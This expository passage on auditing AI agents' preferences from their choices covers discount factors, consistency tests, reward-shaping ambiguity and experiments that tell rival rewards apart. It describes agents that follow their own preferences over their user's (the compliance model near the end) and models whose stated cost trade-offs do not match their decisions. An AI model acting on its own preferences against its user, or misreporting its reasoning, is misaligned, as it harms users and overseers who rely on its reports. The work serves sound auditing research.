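Suppose every wage from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and a worker without a job earns nothing. Accepting a wage w is worth w/(1 − γ) in total. At the lowest acceptable wage, this equals the value of waiting, which gives

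w = γ(50 + w²/200).

The expression in brackets is the average of the higher of w and the next offer. A worker who accepts any wage of 27 or more has a γ of about 0.5, and one who accepts only 63 or more has a γ of about 0.9. A worker who reliably accepts 40 but rejects 60 in the same situation has no lowest acceptable wage, and no discount factor can explain both decisions.

Cook and colleagues recovered discount factors from the models' decisions, but the decisions fitted a stable preference less consistently than decisions in the simple games did. Attempts to steer the models also worked less well. These results matter for long tasks because every method that assumes an agent looks ahead needs a discount factor.

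Answers to questionnaires fit a stable preference more closely. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used 27 standard questions about taking a smaller sum now or a larger one later. Between 85 and 93 per cent of the models' answers fitted a single discount rate, compared with 94 to 96 per cent in two groups of people. The models also appeared far more patient than people. Given Cook and colleagues' results, an auditor shouldn't assume that a discount rate from a questionnaire also describes how an agent plans a task.

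*EconEvals* (2025) offers a model a choice between $100 now and a later sum that rises in small steps. A consistent model should switch to the later payment at some amount and not switch back. The paper calculates an implied interest rate only if the model's answers are consistent enough.

Learning can also make a sequence of choices look inconsistent. In a *bandit task*, a player repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs they can discover only by trying them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared people, language models and standard algorithms on two such tasks. One had two options with fixed average payoffs over ten rounds, and the other had four options whose averages drifted over 300 rounds. Their fullest logit model makes the probability of option k proportional to

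exp([Q(k) + φS(k) + ρL(k)]/σ).

Q(k) is the player's current estimate of the payoff from option k, and S(k) is the uncertainty of that estimate. L(k) is 1 if the player chose option k last time and 0 otherwise. A positive φ means the player deliberately tries uncertain options, and a positive ρ means they tend to repeat their last choice.

Suppose an agent estimates one supplier's worth at 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and a new supplier's at 8 with an uncertainty of 5. With φ = 0.6, the totals are 10.6 and 11, so the agent favours the new supplier. After a few orders, the uncertainty falls and the agent may switch back. An analyst who left out S would mistake the agent's learning for a change of preference. The state therefore has to include what the agent has learned and, if ρ isn't zero, its previous choice.

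Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning made language models explore uncertain options more, bringing them up to human levels in the two-option task. In the task with drifting payoffs, models with reasoning still explored less effectively than people, and models without it fell behind much faster. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, dated from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison with people may not hold for newer ones.

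### Testing consistency without correct answers

None of these tests needs an expert to label the right choice. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using such tests more systematically to evaluate and train AI systems. He starts from theorems showing that choices satisfy certain rules if and only if some objective could explain them. If a set of choices satisfies the rules, then no further test of the same data could reject it by that standard of rationality.

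Afriat's theorem is the most useful of these for purchases. Suppose an agent has $10. When paper costs $2 a box and pens cost $1, it buys four boxes of paper and two pens. When paper costs $1 and pens cost $2, it buys two boxes of paper and four pens. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8. The first purchase implies that the agent prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function that values having more can explain both.

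The *critical cost efficiency index*, a common measure of the size of such violations, is the largest fraction by which the analyst can multiply every budget to make the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.8, because the agent could have bought a basket it apparently liked at least as much for 80 per cent of the money. A value of 1 normally means no contradictions.

The test suits large option sets because it uses only the prices and the baskets the agent bought. With 200 orders, an analyst makes 39,800 direct comparisons and then looks for longer cycles, however many baskets were possible. The test assumes that the agent always has a use for leftover money, which may not be true of an agent filling a fixed list. It also makes no allowance for randomness in the choices, so a logit agent will sometimes fail by chance when two baskets are nearly equal in value.

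A high score can reflect an easy test. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, but the study used relatively few budgets, each covering only two goods. Choices from two budgets can contradict each other only if each budget allows something the other rules out. Language models can answer thousands of such questions for little money, so an auditor can use many goods and choose prices that make contradictions easy to detect.

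Consistency also doesn't show that a preference is a good one. An agent that spent an entire office budget on staples could pass the tests perfectly. Andrews therefore presents them as a supplement to other ways of evaluating a model. He also recommends keeping the model's role fixed within each test, because there is no clear reason its answers as a cautious accountant should agree with its answers as a gambler.

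### A preference of the model or of the prompt

Buchanan and Foster conclude that their results broadly support treating language models as agents with stable, measurable preferences. The models never favoured a dominated portfolio and rarely produced cycles, and the open-weight models' estimated risk aversion was positive under all three wordings. One could instead conclude that an auditor mostly measures the effect of the prompt, because rewording changed Llama 3.1 (8B)'s estimated risk aversion by a factor of 60, while the largest difference between models under the original wording was less than fourfold.

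The evidence supports a narrower version of the first view. The direction of a model's preference is often stable, but its strength is much less so, especially in small models. Willingness to pay, search length and predicted market shares depend on that strength, so an auditor should attribute these figures to a model together with its instructions and the layout of its options. Reasoning may help some models. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning followed the rules of rational choice much more closely. Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning did not reduce position bias, but they greatly reduced it in one model by fine-tuning.

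An agent with a stable preference can still choose differently when the request changes, because the request is part of the state on which the reward depends. A good travel agent, for example, books differently for a student and an executive. But reordering the rooms or rephrasing the same request should make no difference. A useful check is to compare the effects of the two kinds of change. If rephrasing a request changes an agent's weight on price as much as halving the user's budget does, the weight is of little use for prediction.

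A stable preference in one kind of task may also have little effect in another. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream* (2026) found that models had consistent preferences that reliably predicted the advice they gave, but found no evidence that these preferences affected how well the models performed on complex agentic tasks. That second result concerns performance rather than purchases, but it is a reason to test an agent on the task it will be used for.

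Rewording can also change a model's expectations without changing its preferences. For instance, a warmer description might lead it to expect a better hotel. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask models for their probabilities as well as their choices, then estimate the costs that best explain the choices given those probabilities. If the stated probabilities are accurate, an auditor can use this to tell whether a new wording changed the model's expectations or its preferences.

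## Different preferences that produce the same behaviour

Many reward functions can explain an agent's choices equally well, even if the agent passes every consistency test. A longer log won't distinguish them if they all assign the same probability to every action. They may still imply different behaviour under new conditions, which is usually what an auditor wants to predict. Economists call this a problem of *identification*, which concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer.

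### Moving reward between steps

Take any function h that gives each state a number, with h = 0 once the task is over. It turns one reward function, r₁, into another:

r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + γ E h(s') − h(s).

*Reward shaping* assigns each state a number h. The agent gains γh when it moves into a state, where γ is the discount factor, and loses h when it acts there, so these changes to its reward cancel as a run goes on. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Ng and colleagues with showing in 1999 that shaping never changes which policy is best.

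Kang gives a short proof for a logit agent. Let V₁ and Q₁ be the values under r₁, and suppose that the value of each state under r₂ is lower by h(s). Then

Q₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + γ E h(s') − h(s) + γ E[V₁(s') − h(s')] = Q₁(s,a) − h(s).

The terms in h(s') cancel, so the value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, h(s), and the logit probabilities don't change. The log-sum also falls by h(s), which confirms the guess about the values.

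Conversely, two reward functions that produce the same policy must differ by some h. Rearranging the link between behaviour and value gives, for any logit agent,

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E V(s').

If we write this for both reward functions and subtract, log π cancels because the policy is the same, and the difference is a shaping term with h = V₁ − V₂. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established this result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao and colleagues proved it for maximum-entropy agents. So even an analyst who knows the exact policy, γ, σ and how states follow one another still has to choose h.

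Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. The two-step tree used earlier has five rewards and three independent probabilities, which leaves one free number for each of the two states where the agent chooses.

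The analyst can still learn a good deal about whole runs from the log. If γ = 1 and nothing depends on chance, shaping changes the total reward of every run from the same starting state by the same amount, −h(s₀). For the purchasing agent, the analyst can therefore work out how much better one finished basket is than another, in units of noise, but not at which step the agent gains or loses reward.

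Suppose the agent receives a reward of −0.1 per dollar of an item's price when it adds the item to the basket, and 0 when it checks out. Adding a $20 stapler then gives a reward of −2. A rival reward function gives 0 for adding the stapler and −0.1 at checkout for every dollar in the basket. Here h is 0.1 times the total price of the basket in dollars. Each action has the same probability under both functions. But if the operator replaced the checkout with a free "save for later" button with a reward of 0, the agent would still avoid expensive items under the first function and would ignore price under the second.

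Restricting the reward to a few attributes removes most of these rivals. Suppose γ = 1 and each item must have the same reward whatever else is in the basket. Then h must be a constant plus a fixed amount for each item in the basket, and the reward for checking out falls by that sum. If the reward for checking out must also be the same for every basket, the fixed amounts have to be zero. Many of the estimates described so far rely on restrictions like these, and nothing in the log confirms them.

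### A reward function that fits any agent

Choosing h equal to the value function itself gives

r₂(s,a) = σ log π(a|s).

When each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it, every state has a value of zero, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The agent then has no reason to plan ahead, and the immediate rewards alone produce the observed behaviour. A reward function of this kind exists for any policy that gives every action some probability, including one that chooses at random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use it to show that copying a policy by maximum likelihood is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning.

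An auditor who treated a language model's log-probabilities as rewards would be choosing this function. Its predictions would be no better than a copied policy's, because the function contains no separate account of the future that the auditor could change.

### What a wrong anchor does

Analysts usually choose among preferences that produce the same behaviour by fixing the value of one action, the anchor, in each state. In the tree, A ends the task and B leads to final options worth 1, 1 and 0. An analyst might correctly assume that A is worth 1 but wrongly assume that the worst final option is worth −2 instead of 0.

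After B, the log-odds of each better option over the anchor are 1. With the anchor set at −2, the analyst gives both better options a value of −1, so the value of reaching this step is 1.862 − 2 = −0.138. At the start, the log-odds of B over A are 0.862, which must equal r(B) − 0.138 − 1. The analyst therefore estimates B's immediate reward as 2 instead of 0.

The fit is still perfect. The path through B to a better option has a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, as before, and the path to the worst option has 2 − 2 = 0. Now suppose the operator changes the task so that choosing B ends it immediately. With the true rewards, the agent chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e), or 26.9 per cent. Using the inferred rewards, the analyst predicts e²/(e² + e), or 73.1 per cent.

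| | True reward | Anchor set at −2 | Log-probability as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 1 | −1.214 |
| Action B | 0 | 2 | −0.352 |
| Each better final option | 1 | −1 | −0.862 |
| Worst final option (the anchor) | 0 | −2 | −1.862 |
| Probability of B in the original task | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Probability of B if it ends the task | 26.9% | 73.1% | 70.3% |

The analyst went wrong by treating the extra 2 as part of B itself. If the analyst had assigned it to the state that B leads to, it would have disappeared when B no longer led there, and the prediction would have been right. Behaviour in the original task is the same either way, so the auditor could not expose the error by testing the estimates on held-out runs of that task, however many there were.

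Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, which sets the level of the rewards without restricting what preferences the model can represent. This is true for fitting the log, but for predictions about a changed task, the anchor is a factual claim about the agent and can be false.

How far an error spreads depends on whether it is the same in every state. Let e(s) be the amount by which the analyst overestimates the value of state s. If checking out is the anchor and ends the task, e(s) is simply the assumed reward of checking out minus the true one. Every other action's estimated reward is then too high by

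e(s) − γ E e(s').

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the analyst overestimates the reward of checking out by 2 in every state. The estimated rewards of the other actions are then too high by only 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. Now suppose instead that the user asked for a printer, and the agent treats checking out without one as a failure with a reward of −3. If the analyst sets the reward of checking out to 0 in every state, the estimated reward of adding the printer is too high by 3, and that of adding paper beforehand is too high by 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3. The analyst would report that the agent strongly likes printers, when it only avoids leaving the request unfinished. For requests that don't mention a printer, the estimated rewards would predict far too many printer purchases.

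### Noise, patience and beliefs

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the noise scale, the discount factor and the agent's expectations. A difference in any of these can have the same effect on behaviour as a difference in reward.

In a logit model, choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of reward to noise. Suppose an agent is choosing from a list of printers, and its log-odds of choosing the quieter of two otherwise identical ones are 2 when the list is short and 1 when it is long. The agent may care half as much about quietness when the list is long, or its choices may be twice as noisy. If its responses to price and every other attribute also halve, more noise is the simpler explanation, and its trade-offs between attributes haven't changed.

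The ambiguity is worse when the agent's choices contain no noise. Cao and colleagues note that when an agent always takes the best action, an observer can infer only that this action is at least as good as the others. Even a constant reward fits this behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

The discount factor can hide just as easily. Cao and colleagues' theorem holds for every discount factor below 1, so if rewards can depend freely on the state and the action, the analyst can pick any degree of patience and find rewards that fit perfectly. In the tree, with A's reward known to be 1 and the final rewards known as well, the observed odds require

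r(B) = 1.862 × (1 − γ).

A patient agent with γ = 1 that places no value on B itself takes it for what follows. To make the same choices, a completely short-sighted agent must value B itself at 1.862. If B is a search, the auditor can't tell from this log whether the agent searches to find better products or because it likes searching. If B ended the task at once, the first agent would take it 26.9 per cent of the time and the second 70.3 per cent.

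Doubt about whether an action will work has the same effect on choices as impatience. Suppose the agent is fully patient but believes that B works only with probability p and otherwise ends the task with no further reward. Its value for B is then r(B) + 1.862p, and the formula above holds with p in place of γ. An agent that expects one search in ten to crash the shop's website therefore behaves at that step like one with a discount factor of 0.9. An analyst who assumes the agent's expectations are accurate would mistake this doubt for a preference, just as an analyst can mistake an option the agent never saw for one it disliked.

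### How much beliefs can vary unseen

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an agent's beliefs can vary without changing the behaviour an observer has seen. Their assumptions favour the observer, who knows what the agent is maximising and can measure it. The agent is also assumed to be *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer doesn't know the agent's internal model of why those results occur.

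Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The observer wants to know which it would choose for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that 40 per cent of the original patients already had. Among those original patients, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. For every 100 original patients, treatment 1 therefore has 20 more successes than treatment 0 in this group.

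The other 60 patients never had this blood pressure, so the agent may believe anything about how they would respond. At one extreme, it expects treatment 1 to work for all 60 and treatment 0 for none; at the other, it expects the reverse. Treatment 1's lead can therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80, so the observer can't predict the agent's choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match all the observed results. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent; in the other, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent.

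The same calculation shows when prediction is possible. If 90 per cent of the original patients had already had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates, the known part of the lead would be 45 and the unknown part at most 10 in either direction, so the agent would certainly choose treatment 1. Similarly, an auditor can predict a purchasing agent's choices more firmly under a condition that was common in the log, such as toner being out of stock, than under one that hardly ever occurred.

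If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the agent did earlier. A notice that a shop has "updated its delivery terms" might come close to this. The bounds also widen if the agent pursues something slightly different from the measured outcome. Suppose that at least 90 per cent of the patient results recorded as good are also good by the agent's own standard. Treatment 1's lead can then range from −64 to +82, compared with −100 to +100 if no agreement is assumed.

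Bellot and colleagues prove these limits for idealised agents that choose the best decision according to their own model. An auditor estimating preferences knows less, because what the agent maximises is also unknown. But the bounds allow for every internal model that fits the agent's behaviour. An auditor with good reason to exclude some of these models, for instance because the agent has read the supplier's stock records, could predict more.

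### Poor skill or unusual wants

Suppose an agent buys ten single pens at $2 each instead of a pack of ten at $12. It may dislike multipacks, or it may have failed to compare the price per pen. The standard methods assume a logit agent that plans correctly, so they would attribute the choice to a dislike of multipacks.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming how skilled the agent is. They describe an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. They first show that any reward function can explain any policy, if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy.

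A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this fails too:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the observed policy. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the pair.
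2. Starting from the policy, a few more lines of code produce a pair that explains nothing. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always outputs the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. A third reverses the signs of these rewards and has a planner that takes the lowest.
3. These empty pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits, so a preference for simplicity can't be relied on to reject them.

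Another explanation that fits the behaviour of an agent skilfully pursuing a reward function is that the agent has the opposite preferences and systematically acts against them. Describing such an agent takes only a little more code. In the logit model, it corresponds to reversing the signs of both r and σ. Every Q and V also changes sign, but the ratio Q/σ and all the choice probabilities stay the same. Assuming that σ is positive therefore means assuming that the agent tends to choose what it likes.

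Well-chosen changes to the task can usually remove the ambiguity that shaping leaves, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing an agent in many tasks does not necessarily show how skilled it is. Inferring the wrong preferences can also lead to large losses. If a second system acts on behalf of someone whose reward function could be anything, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

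Their argument has two weak points. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in an artificial language the true pair could have the shortest description of all. The proofs therefore require a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as running a planner or reversing a sign are short, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the empty ones. They support this with evidence about people, whose biases vary in detail and whose judgements of what is rational differ. An AI agent trained on a short, explicit reward might have a simpler true pair.

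The main practical reply is that analysts can make assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that modest assumptions about the planner and the reward will be enough to infer the rest from data. They cite work that infers particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. They also cite a first attempt to learn the planner, which starts with a noisily rational model and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically biased agent.

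This reply seems right for most auditing. Assuming a logit agent with known γ and σ leaves only h undetermined, which is a far smaller problem than choosing among all reward functions. Even the weak assumption that an agent prefers not to pay more for an identical item rules out the reversed pair if the agent usually buys the cheaper one. An auditor can also give an AI agent an explicit goal, such as the lowest price per pen, and measure how well the agent pursues it, which is an advantage over studying people. If the agent still buys the single pens, lack of skill is the more likely explanation. These assumptions can't come from the log alone, so the auditor has to state and defend them along with the estimates.

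### Predictions that hold for every reward that fits

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that data can determine what would happen under some changes even when they can't determine the rewards. They consider changes in rewards and in the available options. In both of their examples, firms entering and leaving a market and farmers' use of land, the data determine some predictions but not others.

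The reason is easiest to see with shaping. Suppose r₁ and r₂ differ only by a shaping term, and a change adds a known amount to the reward of some action without changing γ or the transition probabilities. Both reward functions increase by the same amount, so their difference is still the same shaping term and they still predict the same behaviour.

Suppose a price rise lowers the reward of one of the better final options in the tree by 1. With the true rewards, that option falls from 1 to 0, the log-sum after B becomes ln(1 + 2.718 + 1) = 1.551, and the agent takes B 63.4 per cent of the time. With the wrong anchor, the option falls from −1 to −2 and the log-sum becomes −0.449. Adding B's estimated reward of 2 brings the total back to 1.551, so the probability of taking B is still 63.4 per cent. Using log-probabilities as rewards also gives 63.4 per cent.

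The reward functions also make the same predictions after an option is removed, because the remaining rewards still differ only by a shaping term. Without the worst final option, for example, all three predict that the agent takes B 66.7 per cent of the time. An auditor can therefore predict the effect of discontinuing a product without knowing which of these reward functions is right, as long as the logit model holds and the agent knows that the product is gone.

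Other changes are unsafe:

| Change to the tree | True reward | Anchor set at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| One better final option loses 1 | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| The worst final option disappears | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| B's immediate reward doubles | 70.3% | 94.6% |
| γ falls from 1 to 0.5 | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| B ends the task at once | 26.9% | 73.1% |

The percentages are the predicted probabilities of B. Doubling leaves a true reward of 0 unchanged but adds 2 to the analyst's estimate. The cancellation between steps fails if γ changes or if an action leads to a different place. Predictions about new options usually need caution as well, because the log contains no choices that reveal their rewards. The analyst has to construct those rewards from the estimates for existing options, which may differ between the rival functions.

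*Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Scott, Souza-Rodrigues and Kalouptsidi, 2016), an earlier version of the same work, gives exact conditions under which observed choices determine a prediction, and describes them as easy to check. An auditor can roughly check whether a prediction depends on the assumed anchor reward by changing that reward in one state at a time, refitting the model and seeing whether the prediction changes.

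A prediction that changes with the analyst's assumptions can still be useful as a range. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the tightest bounds that the data and assumptions support. For a single number, these bounds form an interval. In the tree, an analyst who assumes only that the anchor is worth between −2 and 0 can conclude that B is worth between 0 and 2. If B ended the task, the agent would take it between 26.9 and 73.1 per cent of the time, which is too wide a range to be of much use. Narrowing the anchor's reward to between −0.5 and 0 lowers the upper limit to 37.8 per cent, so the analyst can conclude that the agent would usually take A.

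Even the safe predictions depend on the assumed noise. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that the analyst uses the noise distribution twice, first to estimate the rewards and again to compute behaviour under the new conditions. For example, if one of two duplicate paper listings disappeared, every reward function in the shaping family would give the same wrong prediction because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

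## Designing observations that tell preferences apart

If an auditor changes the two-step tree so that action B ends the task at once, the agent should take B 26.9 per cent of the time under the true rewards and 73.1 per cent under the wrongly anchored ones. The auditor can rerun an AI agent in the altered task to see which rewards fit, whereas economists can rarely change the circumstances of the people they study to run such a test.

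A few runs are enough here. Each time the agent takes A, the odds in favour of the true rewards rise by a factor of 73.1/26.9, or 2.72, and each time it takes B they fall by the same factor. If the true rewards are right, seven runs will typically bring the odds above 20 to 1. An auditor who goes by whichever option the agent took more often needs 11 runs to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5 per cent, and 23 to keep it below 1 per cent.

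Other alterations provide less evidence, or none if both sets of rewards predict the same response. If B fails half the time instead of always ending the task, the predictions are 48.3 and 71.7 per cent, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 typically takes about 25 runs. Sets of rewards that are more alike also take more runs to tell apart. If the wrong anchor is −0.5 instead of −2, the predictions when B ends the task are 26.9 and 37.8 per cent, and the auditor needs about 200 runs for a 5 per cent error rate.

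The agent has to know about the change. If the operator makes B end the task without telling the agent, the agent still expects the final options and takes B 70.3 per cent of the time. This is close to 73.1 per cent, so the auditor would accept the wrong rewards. The auditor should therefore describe the change in the instructions or the tool description, and can check that the agent understood by asking what B will do. The notice must be specific, because Bellot and colleagues showed that an observer can predict nothing about an agent that knows only that something has changed. The notice's wording could also affect the agent's choices, as rewording alone did for some models in Buchanan and Foster's tests. To measure how much of the effect comes from the wording, the auditor can do a second set of runs with an equally long notice about something irrelevant.

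### Changing where actions lead

The altered tree separates the two candidates and also gives the reward of the anchor action, which the auditor previously had to assume. In the original task, the log-odds of B over A are r(B) + V − r(A) = 0.862, where V is the value of the step after B. In the altered tree, where B ends the task, they are r(B) − r(A) = −1. Subtracting gives V = 1.862. The agent takes the anchor action, the worst final option, 15.5 per cent of the time, so that action's reward is 1.862 + ln 0.155 = 0. The shared level of r(A) and r(B) is still unknown, because adding the same constant to both changes no choice in either version.

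Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose an agent has the same rewards in two environments, which can differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both. In each environment, the policy and the value function together determine the rewards. Setting the two expressions for r(s,a) equal gives

V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁ V₁(s') − V₂(s) + γ₂ E₂ V₂(s') = σ log π₂(a|s) − σ log π₁(a|s).

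The auditor can observe everything on the right-hand side. There is one equation for every action in every state, so n states with k actions each give nk equations for the 2n unknown values. If the environments are different enough, these equations determine the rewards up to a single constant added to all of them. Knowing that a finished task is worth 0 fixes the constant too.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses reward shaping to explain when two environments are "different enough". The comparison fails if one shaping function in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true rewards into the same altered rewards, because those altered rewards would fit the records from both environments.

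Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to check this condition. They put the coefficients of the unknown values into a matrix. The data determine the rewards up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of independent columns, is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 states and five actions, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. Small differences between environments can also be enough. In a grid of 100 cells, the condition held when the chance of a random move was 40 per cent in one environment and 20 per cent in the other.

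An auditor with a simulated shop knows the transition probabilities and can calculate the rank before running the agent. With estimated probabilities, the calculated rank can be wrong, because tiny errors can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix to pass the rank test by a margin that grows with the estimation error. Their simulated experts followed the logit model exactly and had identical rewards in every environment, which an auditor can't assume of a language model.

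Changing the discount factor is harder because a language model has no setting for patience, but a deadline has a similar effect. Cao and colleagues also give conditions for recovering rewards from tasks with a fixed number of steps, provided that the rewards don't change over time. At the last step no future remains, so the log-odds between two actions depend only on their immediate rewards. An auditor can use this to find out why an agent searches so much. If the agent still searches when it knows that this is its last tool call and that it can't act on the results, it can't be searching to make better purchases.

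An auditor cannot infer some rewards, no matter how many environments they try. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any state that includes an *exogenous variable*, one that changes regardless of what the agent does. Suppose an agent receives a bonus for every step it takes on a Monday. In a task of fixed length, it gets the same bonus whatever it chooses, so the bonus never affects its behaviour. The bonus matters only if the agent later gains control over when it acts, such as when it places orders.

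Restricting the reward to known features can make it identifiable. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states and exogenous productivity, two environments gave a rank of 552 instead of the required 799, so they could not identify the reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same two environments determined all three weights exactly.

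Even without that assumption, the data were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment where productivity varied far more. Such predictions work when observing the agent in the third environment would not narrow down the rewards any further, because every reward function that fits the first two environments then also gives the right policy in the third. In a grid with changing winds, observing experts in four environments was enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution of winds. An auditor who only wants to predict purchases at a new shop can therefore stop testing before the rewards are fully known.

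### Changing the menu

A purchasing agent may follow its user's preferences on some occasions and its own on others. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models this as a mixture of two logit models. The probability of choosing option i from menu S is

P(i,S) = α u(i)/Σ u(j) + (1 − α) v(i)/Σ v(j), summing over every option j in S.

Here u(i) and v(i) are the exponentials of option i's value to the user and to the agent. The parameter α is *compliance*, the probability that the agent follows the user. *Alignment* is how similar u and v are. An agent may comply almost every time even if its preferences are very different from the user's.

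Suppose the user's own choices are known, and that the menus and choice probabilities are as follows.

| Menu | User | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, toner, staples | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Paper, toner | 3/5, 2/5 | 7/15, 8/15 |

The agent appears indifferent between paper and toner on the first menu alone, but removing staples raises the odds of toner over paper from 1 to 8/7. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so explaining it takes a mixture of logit models rather than a single one. If the agent itself likes staples, it mostly buys staples when it follows its own preferences, so its purchases of paper and toner come mainly from following the user. Without staples, its own preferences have more influence on the choice between the two.

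The size of the change reveals α. Let S be the longer menu, T the shorter one and H the user's choice probabilities. Suleymanov compares two quantities:

Δ = P(paper,S) P(toner,T) − P(toner,S) P(paper,T)

Φ = P(paper,S) H(toner,T) + H(paper,S) P(toner,T) − P(toner,S) H(paper,T) − H(toner,S) P(paper,T).

Δ measures how far the agent's odds change between the menus, and Φ is the same comparison between the agent and the user. Substituting the mixture into both gives Δ = α(1 − α)K and Φ = (1 − α)K, with the same K in each, so Δ/Φ = α. In this example Δ is 1/45 and Φ is 2/45, so the agent follows its user half the time. Removing the user's share from the agent's choices leaves probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for paper, toner and staples, so the agent's own ranking is the reverse of the user's.

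Measuring this takes many runs, because the change in the odds is small. With only these two menus, the auditor would need about 3,000 runs of each to estimate α with a standard error of 0.1, even with perfect knowledge of the user's choices. Adding menus or reading an open-weight model's probabilities directly would help. The auditor can invent the user, since Suleymanov allows synthetic choices to serve as the agent's guide.

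Without data on the user, the auditor needs at least four options and can't tell which preferences are the user's and which are the agent's. If an agent follows u three-quarters of the time and v one-quarter, its choices look the same whether u belongs to the user or to the agent. In Suleymanov's example with four options, the auditor can recover both sets of preferences from the choices but can't tell whether α is 3/4 or 1/4. Apart from unusual cases, the auditor can also work out how far the two sets differ. An auditor could then change the user's stated preferences and repeat the test. If the agent's own preferences stay the same, the set that changes must be the user's.

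If removing options never changes the odds between those that remain, and the agent chooses exactly as its user would, the method can't distinguish full compliance from full alignment. The difference matters if the agent is later updated, because a slight drop in compliance does little harm when the agent shares its user's preferences but can do a lot when it has opposite ones.

A change in the odds doesn't prove that there are two sets of preferences. Position effects may also change the odds, as in Buchanan and Foster's tests, where no user had given the models preferences to follow. But an auditor can also check whether Δ/Φ is the same, and between 0 and 1, for every pair of options and menus where the odds change, as the mixture model requires. Position effects would satisfy this condition only by coincidence. Suleymanov's results are theorems and worked examples, so it is still unknown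 whether real agents meet this condition.

### Asking what the agent expects

Suppose an agent pays $10 to insure an order against late delivery. If it thinks the chance of a delay is 20 per cent, it must value avoiding one at $50 or more. If it thinks the chance is 5 per cent, it must value avoiding one at $200 or more. The purchase alone doesn't distinguish a pessimistic agent from one that strongly dislikes delays, but the auditor can ask the agent how likely it thinks a delay is.

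Yamin and colleagues did this with four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then fitted a logit model to estimate the ratios between the penalties for false alarms, missed cases and deferrals.

The table shows the percentage of each model's decisions that were the best ones given its stated probability and a particular set of costs. The first column uses the costs each model said it would apply, and the others use fitted costs. In the last two columns, the decision prompt also included a probability.

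| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted, with the model's own probability in the prompt | Fitted, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 |

The fitted costs described the decisions much better than the models' own accounts did. An auditor can therefore ask a model what it expects, but shouldn't rely on it to explain its trade-offs. The baseline scores are less impressive than they look because some models almost always deferred on some tasks. A deferral cost near zero easily explains that behaviour, and an auditor can learn little from it about how the model weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

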